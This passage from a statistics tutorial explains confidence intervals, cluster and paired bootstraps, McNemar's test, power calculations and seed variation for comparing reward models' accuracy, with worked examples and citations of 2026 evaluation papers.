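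So the choice hardly matters for A's 700 out of 1,000. Wilson is safer for a category with only a few dozen comparisons, or one that the reward model gets nearly all right. In Python, SciPy computes it with `binomtest(700, 1000).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`. But like the coin formula, Wilson's interval assumes independent comparisons.

### Redrawing prompts instead of comparisons

A's 1,000 comparisons come from only 400 prompts, so they probably aren't independent. The plain bootstrap doesn't account for this because it draws each comparison separately instead of keeping comparisons that share a prompt together.

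The cluster bootstrap draws whole prompts. If it draws a prompt twice, all of that prompt's comparisons count twice.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    drawn = draw 400 prompts with replacement
    save (marks added up over drawn) / (comparisons in drawn)
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved values
```

The prompts have one to four comparisons each, so the redrawn sets vary in size, mostly between about 955 and 1,045 comparisons. Each set's accuracy must therefore use the number of comparisons in that set as its denominator, not 1,000.

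A formula shows how much wider the interval should get. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between A's results on two comparisons from the same prompt. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if A always gets either all or none of a prompt's comparisons right. A group of $m$ comparisons contains $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs, and each pair adds $\rho\,p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number right:

$$m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p) = m\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

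The variance of the accuracy is therefore $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent comparisons. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 2.5 comparisons per prompt and an assumed correlation of 0.2, it is $1 + 1.5 \times 0.2 = 1.3$. The interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{1.3} = 1.14$, from 0.70 ± 0.028 to 0.70 ± 0.032.

This calculation assumes that all prompts have the same number of comparisons. In the invented test set the number varies, and prompts with four comparisons supply 400 of the 1,000. The average comparison therefore shares its prompt with 2 others instead of 1.5, which raises the factor to $1 + 2 \times 0.2 = 1.4$ and the half-width to 0.034.

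In practice, the developers would compute the interval from A's results without assuming a correlation. Suppose those results are as follows.

| Comparisons per prompt | None right | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right | 4 right | Sum of squared surpluses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 76 | | | | 18.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 32 | 58 | | | 45.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 19 | 31 | 43 | | 89.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 21 | 29 | 31 | 148.4 |

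A prompt's surplus is the number of comparisons A got right minus the number expected at an accuracy of 0.70. If A got all four comparisons for a prompt right, the surplus is $4 - 2.8 = 1.2$, and its square is 1.44. Adding up the squares over all prompts gives the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for grouped questions. For a large test set, his formula amounts to

$$\text{clustered standard error} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\,(c_g - \hat p\, m_g)^2},$$

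where $m_g$ is the number of comparisons for prompt $g$ and $c_g$ is the number A got right. The squares sum to 301.6, so the standard error is $\sqrt{301.6}/1000 = 0.0174$. The resulting interval runs from 0.666 to 0.734, and a cluster bootstrap should give nearly the same one. If the comparisons had been independent, the sum would have been about 210.

Developers can also use the design effect to decide how to spend an annotation budget. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 comparisons give a half-width of 0.028 if each has its own prompt, 0.036 if 250 prompts have four each, and 0.048 if 100 prompts have ten each. Adding comparisons for the same 400 prompts can't bring the half-width below 0.020, so going lower requires new prompts.

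### Other things that comparisons share

Comparisons may share a response as well as a prompt. If people compare every pair among four responses to a prompt, each response appears in three of the six comparisons, so scoring one bad response far too highly can make a reward model get three comparisons wrong. Redrawing whole prompts accounts for these linked errors, since all the comparisons with that response belong to the same prompt. If one conversation supplies several prompts, the developers should redraw whole conversations.

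The same rule applies to repeated measurements. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 965 questions about future events and sampled five forecasts per question. To compute intervals, they resampled the questions 2,000 times and kept all five forecasts for each question drawn. Treating the 4,825 forecasts as independent would have ignored that the five forecasts for a question are scored against the same outcome. Likewise, if five people label each pair of responses in a test set, the bootstrap should resample the pairs and keep all five labels for each pair drawn.

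Annotators are harder to deal with because one person usually labels comparisons from many prompts, and several people may label comparisons from the same prompt. An annotator who always prefers the longer answer will affect the reward model's results on everything they label. Frick and colleagues collected votes from 6,120 people, who contributed an average of 2.6 comparisons each, so a person is a sensible unit to redraw in that dataset.

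If results are correlated both within prompts and within annotators, the developers can compute the variance three times, once by redrawing prompts, once by redrawing annotators and once by redrawing single comparisons. They add the first two variances and subtract the third, which would otherwise count twice. If some annotators labeled several comparisons for the same prompt, the developers instead subtract the variance from redrawing groups of comparisons that share both a prompt and an annotator.

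Some test sets avoid the problem. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each user contributes only one question, and each question has one pair of responses, one that fits the user's wishes and one that doesn't. Redrawing single comparisons is therefore reasonable.

### How much the grouping matters in real data

The assumed correlation of 0.2 is plausible, but the effect of correlation in published evaluations ranges from almost none to very large. Most of this evidence comes from language models answering questions, not from reward models.

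Miller compared clustered standard errors with ordinary ones for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered errors were 1.10 times as large on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, both of which have several questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains 250 school math problems, each in ten languages. Putting this ratio and a group size of ten into the design effect formula gives a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

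*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a high correlation on one benchmark and a low one on another. GSM-Symbolic turns each math problem into a template and generates many variants from it. A small math model's results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04 across 129 publicly submitted systems.

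A's half-width would be 0.030 if the correlation were 0.04, and 0.045 if it were 0.74. A correlation of 1 would raise it only to 0.049, because A's test set has few comparisons per prompt. The correlation also differs between models tested on the same questions. On SWE-bench Verified, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. So the correlation measured for one reward model is only a rough guide to another's.

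The data in *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) are closer to preference data. Four language models each proposed a research test for each of 200 groups of related papers. Comparing the four proposals in pairs gave six comparisons per group, or 1,200 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair twice, with the order of the proposals reversed the second time. It chose the same proposal both times in 950 comparisons, and Wang and colleagues used those to fit a Bradley–Terry score to each of the four models.

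They bootstrapped these scores in two ways, redrawing either single pairs or whole groups of six, with 10,000 repetitions each. Redrawing whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width, redrawing pairs | 0.268 | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.277 |
| Width, redrawing groups | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.333 |
| Increase | 11% | 22% | 27% | 20% |

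These are full widths of intervals for fitted ability scores, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a reward model's accuracy. For comparison, A's interval widened by about 20%. The four models were far enough apart that their ranking stayed the same in every repetition of both bootstraps.

### When there are too few groups

The cluster bootstrap needs many groups because it estimates how much groups differ using only the groups in the test set. To measure how quickly it becomes unreliable with fewer groups, Qiu repeatedly drew test sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from varying numbers of templates and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full collection.

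| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.027 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.039 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.066 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.092 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Intervals that ignored the templates stayed about 0.135 wide even as the true spread more than tripled. The cluster bootstrap did much better, but its coverage was still too low with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, its coverage was 0.82 for 40 tasks from four projects and 0.53 for 40 tasks from two. With one project it was zero, because every redrawn set is then identical to the original.

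The choice of method can also change how people read a borderline result. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) used 20 prompts to test whether further training had changed how a model reacts to being told it is under evaluation. The paper's formula gave a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) of 0.050, the customary threshold, while a bootstrap over the 20 prompts gave 0.062.

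A's 400 prompts are enough to resample, but many labeling projects have only a handful of annotators. Resampling five annotators would probably give an interval that is much too narrow. To correct for this, Qiu estimates the correlation from other data and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. With the correlation estimated from 15 other questions, this brought coverage back to between 0.93 and 0.98 on the test sets with fewer than 100 templates. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group. It was the only method in their simulations with correct coverage on small grouped test sets.

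### Averages over categories

The bootstrap is also convenient when the reported number is an average of category scores. One redraws comparisons separately within each category, keeping its size fixed, and then averages the category accuracies.

Giving each category equal weight can make the interval wider, because the smallest categories have the noisiest accuracies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on RewardBench 2, the half-width is about 2.2 points if the six domains are weighted equally and 1.8 points if the prompts are weighted equally. The two smallest domains, precise instruction following and Ties, contain 14% of the prompts but contribute about two thirds of the variance of the equally weighted domain average. These figures treat each domain score as the share of prompts Gemini got right, which is only roughly true because Gemini's ties earn partial credit.

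When categories are similar in size, the average over categories and the average over comparisons are about equally precise. The reward model internlm2-7b-reward had accuracies of 0.660, 0.717 and 0.750 on the three categories of Personalized RewardBench, which contain 767, 989 and 1,074 comparisons. The coin formula gives half-widths of 0.034, 0.028 and 0.026. The model's accuracy is 0.709 averaged over categories and 0.714 averaged over comparisons, both with a half-width of 0.017.

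For an average of simple accuracies, a formula still works. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the $K$ categories' squared standard errors, divided by $K$. The bootstrap is easier if a category's score has several parts, as in Ties, or if prompts contribute comparisons to more than one category, in which case one should redraw prompts across the whole test set. It is also useful for the difference between two reward models' scores, as long as each repetition uses the same redrawn comparisons for both.

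### What the interval leaves out

A's interval of 0.666 to 0.734 covers only the error from having tested A on a limited sample of prompts and comparisons.

The bootstrap interval doesn't account for bias in the labels, whether they come from people or a language model. Wang and colleagues asked three people to judge a sample of their comparisons. Among the pairs where the language model had chosen the same proposal both times, a majority of the three people preferred one proposal in 39, and their choice matched the model's in 34 of those. The bootstrap only resamples the existing labels, so it can't show whether the language model or the people were wrong in the other five.

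The interval also applies only to prompts like those in the test set. Miller's formulas treat the test prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 0.80 on everyday prompts and 0.60 on programming prompts, and the test set contains equal numbers of both. Its accuracy on the test set will be about 0.70. If 80% of the prompts in actual use are about programming, its accuracy in use is 0.64, which lies outside A's interval. A larger test set with the same mix would only narrow the interval around 0.70.

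The way people select a test set can cause such a shift without anyone noticing. Qiu drew software projects with equal probability and then took tasks from each, which overrepresented small projects. The average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. Redrawing projects doesn't correct this, because redrawn sets have the same imbalance.

Finally, the interval applies only to A as already trained. Retraining A with another random seed would produce a somewhat different reward model with its own true accuracy. Turtel and colleagues, for example, used only one training seed for each method in their main comparison, so they couldn't use redrawn questions to estimate how much the results would vary between training runs.

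### Uncertainty about a single score

Some researchers put a range on each score a reward model gives, which is easy to confuse with an interval on the model's accuracy. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods for computing this range. One adds several small output networks, called heads, to one language model. Each head scores the response, and the average of their scores becomes the reward. The range extends above and below that average by a chosen multiple of the standard deviation of the heads' scores.

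Suppose three heads give the preferred response scores of 1.7, 2.1 and 2.5, and the rejected response 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. The averages are 2.1 and 1.3, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3. If each range extends one standard deviation either side of its average, the ranges are 1.7 to 2.5 and 1.0 to 1.6. They don't overlap, so *RewardUQ* would count this as a confident prediction. With two standard deviations, the ranges are 1.3 to 2.9 and 0.7 to 1.9. These overlap, so the prediction would count as unconfident.

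A developer can use ranges like these to choose which responses to send to human annotators, or to steer a policy away from responses with uncertain scores. The ranges can also be wrong, because heads trained on the same biased labels may make the same mistake. *RewardUQ* therefore checks the ranges against held-out comparisons and counts how often confident predictions are right or wrong. A larger test set makes those counts more precise and narrows the interval on the reward model's accuracy, but it doesn't change the ranges around individual scores.

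## Deciding whether one reward model is more accurate than another

Reward model B got 720 of the 1,000 invented comparisons right and reward model A got 700. To judge whether B is really more accurate, the developers need an interval on the difference between the two accuracies. The separate intervals aren't enough, because both models scored the same comparisons, and an unusually hard test set would have lowered both accuracies.

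### Counting the disagreements

Suppose the two models' results match up as follows.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| A wrong | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 840 comparisons, so B's lead comes entirely from the 160 discordant comparisons, which only one model gets right. B is right on 90 of these and A on 70.

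Give each comparison a difference of +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is B's lead, $\delta = (90-70)/1000 = 0.020$. The squared difference is 1 for every discordant comparison and 0 for the rest, so its average is the discordant share, $d = 0.160$. Since the variance is the average square minus the square of the average,

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.160-0.0004}{1000}} = 0.0126.$$

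The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.005 to 0.045. It contains zero, so the developers can't rule out that A is as accurate as B or slightly better, but B could also lead by four points.

If each model had its own set of 1,000 comparisons, the variances of the two accuracies would add up. The standard error would be 0.0203 and the interval 0.020 ± 0.040. Pairing helps because the models tend to find the same comparisons hard. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes the variance of the difference as

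$$p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. In the example $\rho$ is 0.61, and the terms are 0.2100 + 0.2016 − 0.2520 = 0.1596, which equals $d-\delta^2$.

The same two accuracies can be strong or weak evidence that B is more accurate than A, depending on how often the models disagree. In every row of this table, A is right on 700 comparisons and B on 720.

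| Only B right | Only A right | Discordant share | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.011 to 0.029 |
| 90 | 70 | 0.160 | −0.005 to 0.045 |
| 216 | 196 | 0.412 | −0.020 to 0.060 |

The last row is what one would expect if the models' errors were unrelated. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a leaderboard that lists only accuracies, because they need each model's result on every comparison.

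### The paired bootstrap

With a small change, the bootstrap also works for the difference between two models' accuracies. Each repetition draws one test set, computes both models' accuracies on it, and saves the difference.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    drawn = draw 400 prompts with replacement
    save (accuracy of B on drawn) - (accuracy of A on drawn)
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved differences
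```

As with a single accuracy, this gives nearly the same interval as the formula if the comparisons are independent, but it also handles tied scores, category averages and comparisons that share a prompt.

A common mistake is to draw one test set for A and another for B, which undoes the pairing and returns the interval to ±0.040. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 500 questions, in which one model scored higher than the other at every step of training. When the questions were redrawn separately for each model, the lower-scoring model came out ahead on many of the redrawn sets.

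Grouping affects the difference less predictably than it affects a single accuracy. If a prompt is hard for both models, its difficulty largely cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. The differences within a prompt can still be correlated, and this correlation is high if B tends to beat A on all the comparisons for some prompts and lose on all the comparisons for others. If the correlation were 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1.2 and the interval would run from −0.007 to 0.047.

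### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar's 1947 test uses only the discordant comparisons. If A and B are equally accurate, each discordant comparison is as likely to favor one as the other, so the 160 results should look like tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 90 to 70, in either direction. The binomial distribution gives 0.13, so equally accurate models would produce a split this uneven fairly often.

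There is also a quick approximation,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(90-70)^2}{90+70} = 2.5,$$

which gives a p-value of 0.11. It is less reliable when there are few discordant comparisons. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) therefore uses the exact binomial version to compare reward models, since some of its categories have as few as 47 comparisons.

The approximation can matter even on a large test set if the result is borderline. Kotawala compared the language models gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Their accuracy differed by 0.46 percentage points, or about 46 questions. The approximate p-value was 0.049 and the exact one was 0.054, and the paired bootstrap interval contained zero. The two p-values are too close to treat as different findings.

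Even when two models rarely disagree, there can be convincing evidence that one is more accurate if it is right in most of the disagreements. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) tested a new way of using language models as judges on parts of RewardBench 2. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the new method corrected 21 of the old method's errors and introduced 5 new ones, for an exact p-value of 0.0025. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the published totals imply 17 corrections and 7 new errors, for a p-value of 0.06. The paper also pools both judges' results, for a total of 38 corrections and 12 new errors and a p-value of 0.0003. The pooled p-value is probably too small, because the test treats the two judges' results as independent even though both judged the same questions.

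On very small test sets, even a paired test may fail to distinguish two models. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant comparisons, even if they all favor the same model. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) compared six language models on the same 30 court cases. The models' separate intervals overlapped, so the paper used McNemar's test as a more powerful check. Most of the rankings still weren't distinguishable from chance, and the paper treats them as only weakly supported.

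### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

People often conclude that two models don't differ in accuracy because their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose the developers collect 5,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 and find the same accuracies and the same discordant share.

| | 1,000 comparisons | 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy | 0.672 to 0.728 | 0.687 to 0.713 |
| B's accuracy | 0.692 to 0.748 | 0.708 to 0.732 |
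| B's lead, ignoring the pairing | −0.020 to 0.060 | 0.002 to 0.038 |
| B's lead, paired | −0.005 to 0.045 | 0.009 to 0.031 |

With 5,000 comparisons, the separate intervals still overlap between 0.708 and 0.713, but the paired interval is well above zero. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for the split of 450 to 350.

The overlap rule would be too strict even if A and B had been tested on different comparisons. The intervals don't overlap only if the gap in accuracy exceeds the sum of their half-widths, which is 0.025 here. With separate samples, the sampling errors would partly cancel, so the half-width for the difference would be the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, or 0.018. Pairing reduces it to 0.011. If two intervals computed this way don't overlap, the paired interval also excludes zero, so the rule can be too strict but never too lenient.

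*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against the overlap rule for this reason. It used 635 rules to test ways of turning written instructions into automated workflows, and the intervals on individual scores extended 15 to 25 points to either side. For GPT-5.3-chat, a pipeline with separate steps beat a single prompt by 24.3 points (p < 0.001, McNemar's test). McNemar's test treats the rules as independent, but many belong to the same scenario, which the paper's intervals take into account. The 24.3-point gap would probably still be significant if the test did the same, but a narrower one might not be.

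### How many comparisons a small gap takes

If B's true lead is two percentage points, a test set of 1,000 comparisons will usually fail to detect it. The lead is only 1.58 standard errors, so the paired interval would exclude zero in about 35% of such test sets. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test, and they usually aim for 80%.

To reach 80%, the true gap must be 2.80 standard errors: 1.96 to exclude zero, plus 0.84 because the measured gap falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one only 20% of the time. Setting $\delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

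$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

For a gap of 0.020 and a discordant share of 0.16, that is about 3,100 comparisons. The table gives the number for other cases.

| True gap | 10% discordant | 16% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,800 | 12,600 | 23,500 |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 3,100 | 5,900 |
| 0.05 | 310 | 490 | 930 |

These figures assume independent comparisons. With the correlation of 0.1 from above and the same mix of prompts, the 3,100 would rise to about 3,800. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed, so trying to confirm a lead of half a point is rarely worthwhile.

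The discordant share has to be estimated from a pilot test or similar models. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reports about 90% power to detect a 10-point improvement with 156 comparisons. By the formula above, that power requires a discordant share of about 16%. If the two models disagreed on 30% of comparisons, the power would be only about 64%.

Standard sample-size calculators can overstate the number of questions needed because many of them assume two separate samples. Across 40 pairs of language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired formula typically requires less than half as many questions as the formula for separate samples. Some calculators return the size of each of two samples, and people may multiply this by $1-\rho$ to allow for pairing, but this gives too few questions. For accuracies of 0.65 and 0.60 and a correlation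 of 0.30, it gives 515 questions, when the correct number is 1,028.

Kotawala also checked whether published leaderboards used enough questions to detect the gaps they display. For 11 of the 40 pairs, there were too few questions to detect a true gap of the displayed size with 80% power. The same was true of 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbors in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Allowing for correlation within the test's 14 subjects raised this to 6 of 9, although an estimate from 14 groups is rough. This standard is stricter than statistical significance, requiring a measured gap of at least 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96, so a gap that fails it may still be real.

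Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that two models are equally accurate. To show that, one has to decide how large a difference would matter and check that the whole interval lies within that margin. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with a margin of one percentage point for reward models trained on softened labels, which give the preferred response a probability slightly below 1. In one comparison, softening changed accuracy by −0.09 points, with an interval from −0.66 to 0.49, so they counted the models as equivalent. The interval for B's lead over A runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the developers can't claim either that the models differ or that they're equivalent to within a point.

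### Choosing the best of many

Developers rarely compare only two models. Suppose they train ten versions with the same true accuracy, and any two disagree on 16% of the 1,000 test comparisons. The difference between two versions' measured accuracies then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16/1000} = 0.0126$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.0089, the standard deviation of the sampling error specific to each version. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top version's measured accuracy will be on average about 1.4 points above its true accuracy.

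With 20 versions, the inflation would be 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 points if their errors were independent. If some versions are truly more accurate than others, the inflation is smaller still, because part of the winner's lead comes from a real difference in accuracy.

Picking the best of ten versions also makes a false discovery more likely. Suppose none of the ten is better than the developers' current model, which also disagrees with each of them on 16% of comparisons. The best one will still look significantly better than the current model about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single version chosen in advance. If the developers instead test all 45 pairs among the ten versions, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 63%.

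The cleanest remedy is to test the winner against the current model on a fresh test set. This requires more labels, and with 1,000 new comparisons the confidence interval still has a half-width of 0.025.

If no more labels are available, the developers can widen the intervals with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of comparisons. When they compare ten versions with the current model, each interval runs from the 0.25th to the 99.75th percentile of the paired bootstrap, and the half-width grows from 0.025 to 0.035. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same correction for 21 comparisons between seven combinations of reward functions. The significance threshold became 0.05/21 = 0.0024, so a comparison with a p-value of 0.04 no longer counted as significant.

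Holm's method has the same guarantee against false discoveries as the Bonferroni correction but misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests $m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), which compared a model for planning scientific work with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 28 of 30 tests had p-values below 0.05, and 26 remained significant after Holm's correction. These corrections limit false claims, but they don't lower the winner's measured accuracy, which is still too high on average.

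The developers can also avoid the problem by naming one comparison before they see any test results. For instance, they could commit to comparing the last checkpoint of the version trained on new data with the current model. Lin and colleagues always evaluated the model from the end of training, so they didn't need to correct for choosing among checkpoints.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) saved a checkpoint every 500 steps over 8,000 steps of training and, for each task, reported the checkpoint that scored best on that same task. It then computed paired bootstrap intervals for the selected checkpoints. Choosing the best of 16 checkpoints inflates every method's score. The inflation cancels in a comparison only if it is equal for both methods, and a method whose accuracy varies more between checkpoints gains more.

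Stopping early is another form of selection. If developers test after every batch of new labels and stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, each test adds another chance of a false positive. Kotawala applied a method that allows for continuous checking and found that it roughly doubled the gap needed to declare a difference.

Showing that one reward is better than another requires a direct test between the two trained models. Comparing their p-values against the base model isn't enough. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the model trained with one kind of reward differed significantly from the base model (p = 0.017) and the model trained with another didn't (p = 0.097). These results don't show that the first reward is better than the second.

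### A better checkpoint or a better training method

The interval from −0.005 to 0.045 applies to two finished models, so it's the right one for developers choosing between them. Developers comparing the training methods also have to consider that another run of the same method would have produced a different model. The random seed determines things like the starting values of the output layer, and researchers usually repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the result varies.

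Lin and colleagues trained reward models with several loss functions, using three seeds for each, and tested them on 22,561 comparisons from 12,554 prompts. The table shows percent accuracy for the models trained on ordinary labels. NormBT and APLOT are modified versions of the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Seed | Bradley–Terry | NormBT | APLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 74.32 | 74.53 | 73.78 |
| 17 | 74.88 | 74.90 | 73.79 |
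| 29 | 74.55 | 74.49 | 73.62 |
| Average | 74.58 | 74.64 | 73.73 |

Bradley–Terry is more accurate than NormBT with seed 29 and less accurate with the other two seeds, so a single run of each could have supported either conclusion. APLOT is less accurate than Bradley–Terry with every seed, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. This is much better evidence of a difference between the methods, at least for the small language model that Lin and colleagues used.

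A paired test can find a significant difference between two runs of the same method. The Bradley–Terry runs with seeds 7 and 17 differ by 0.56 points. If they order 16% of the comparisons differently, the interval on this gap runs from 0.04 to 1.08 points, before any allowance for grouping. That rate is plausible, since retrained copies of one model in *Poolwise* ordered 15 to 19% of pairs differently. So the second run may be more accurate than the first, but the training method can't be the reason, because both runs used the same one.

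The seed matters more with a larger test set, because more test data reduces sampling error but not the variation between runs. The three Bradley–Terry accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.28 points, so the difference between single runs of two methods would vary by about 0.40 points from seed to seed. The sampling error is much larger than that with 1,000 comparisons, at 1.26 points, but only about 0.27 points with 22,561.

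To get one interval that covers both, researchers redraw prompts and seeds together:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    drawn_prompts = draw the test prompts with replacement
    drawn_seeds = draw the training seeds with replacement
    for each drawn seed:
        gap = (accuracy of method B) - (accuracy of method A) on drawn_prompts
    save the average gap
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved averages
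```

Each repetition must score every model on the same redrawn prompts. If both methods used the same seeds, with matching starting values and data order, drawing a seed should select both models trained with it. Otherwise, seeds should be drawn separately for each method. Lin and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions with three matched seeds, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 2,000 with five.

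Redrawing seeds in the bootstrap can't make up for having few of them. With three seeds, one repetition in nine contains the same run three times. The bootstrap also measures spread around the average of the three observed runs, which makes the estimated standard error from seeds about 18% too small. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have only three independent training runs.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* trained ten models per method but computed its intervals by resampling only the test examples and averaging over the ten seeds. The intervals therefore describe how much the average for those ten models would vary on other test examples, but not how much it would change with ten new training runs. This omission matters less with ten seeds than with three, but the intervals are still somewhat too narrow for a claim about the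 method.

Another approach is to run a separate paired test for each training seed. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe what a reward model rewards, then measured how often its descriptions predicted which of two responses the reward model had scored higher. Their system beat GPT-4o by 9.9, 8.4 and 9.5 percentage points with three training seeds, and all three paired bootstrap intervals excluded zero.

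Each of those intervals applies to one trained system. All three tests used the same 300 pairs of responses, so they aren't independent confirmations, and an unusually favorable sample would have helped every run. He and colleagues separately report a standard deviation between seeds of 0.75 points. This is so small compared with the average lead of 9.3 points that a combined interval would almost certainly exclude zero as well.

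Separate tests for each seed are harder to interpret when the lead is small. In *Decision-Centric Research*, the adjusted p-value for one type of task was 0.054 with one seed and below 0.05 with the other two. Counting this as two wins out of three leaves out the size of the average lead and its uncertainty. An interval on the average lead, computed by resampling both test cases and seeds, would show both.

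## Testing against chance and against simple rules

The developers can't yet say whether reward model B is more accurate than A, but they can easily show that both do better than guessing. Beating simple rules such as "pick the longer response" is a harder test.

### The threshold for beating chance

The null hypothesis is that the scores carry no information about the labels. Each comparison is then like a toss of a fair coin, and the standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/n} = 0.5/\sqrt{n}$. An accuracy above 0.5 is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away, so the threshold is

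$$0.5 + \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Independent comparisons | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.639 |
| 100 | 0.598 |
| 300 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 0.531 |
| 16,038 | 0.508 |

An accuracy of 0.65 exceeds the threshold with about 45 independent comparisons, or about 50 under the exact binomial test. Most test sets are far larger than that, so we learn little about a reward model from the fact that it beats chance. An accuracy well below 0.5 is also evidence against the null hypothesis, because it means the model tends to prefer what people reject.

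When a reward model picks one response out of four, chance accuracy is 0.25, and the threshold for beating chance is about $0.25 + 0.85/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. For the 160 precise instruction following prompts in RewardBench 2, the threshold is 0.317.

Comparisons that share a prompt raise the threshold. If grouping multiplies the variance by 1.4, as in the earlier calculation for A, the threshold for 1,000 comparisons rises from 0.531 to 0.537. A's accuracy of 0.700 is still more than ten standard errors above chance.

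One can also test the null hypothesis by simulation. In each round, one tosses a coin for every prompt, swaps the preferred and rejected responses in all of a prompt's comparisons if its coin lands heads, and then recomputes the accuracy. After 10,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds with an accuracy at least as far from 0.5 as the observed accuracy. This method keeps tied scores and the grouping of comparisons by prompt intact.

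### A borderline case with 92 pairs

On a small test set, it can be unclear whether a model even beats chance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research. The models were judges, not trained reward models, but the same statistics apply.

Experienced researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. The benchmark contains 92 pairs built from 50 proposals. In each pair, one researcher's ratings of the two proposals differed by at least two points. A judge is right if it picks the proposal with the higher rating. Of the 19 models tested as judges, Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

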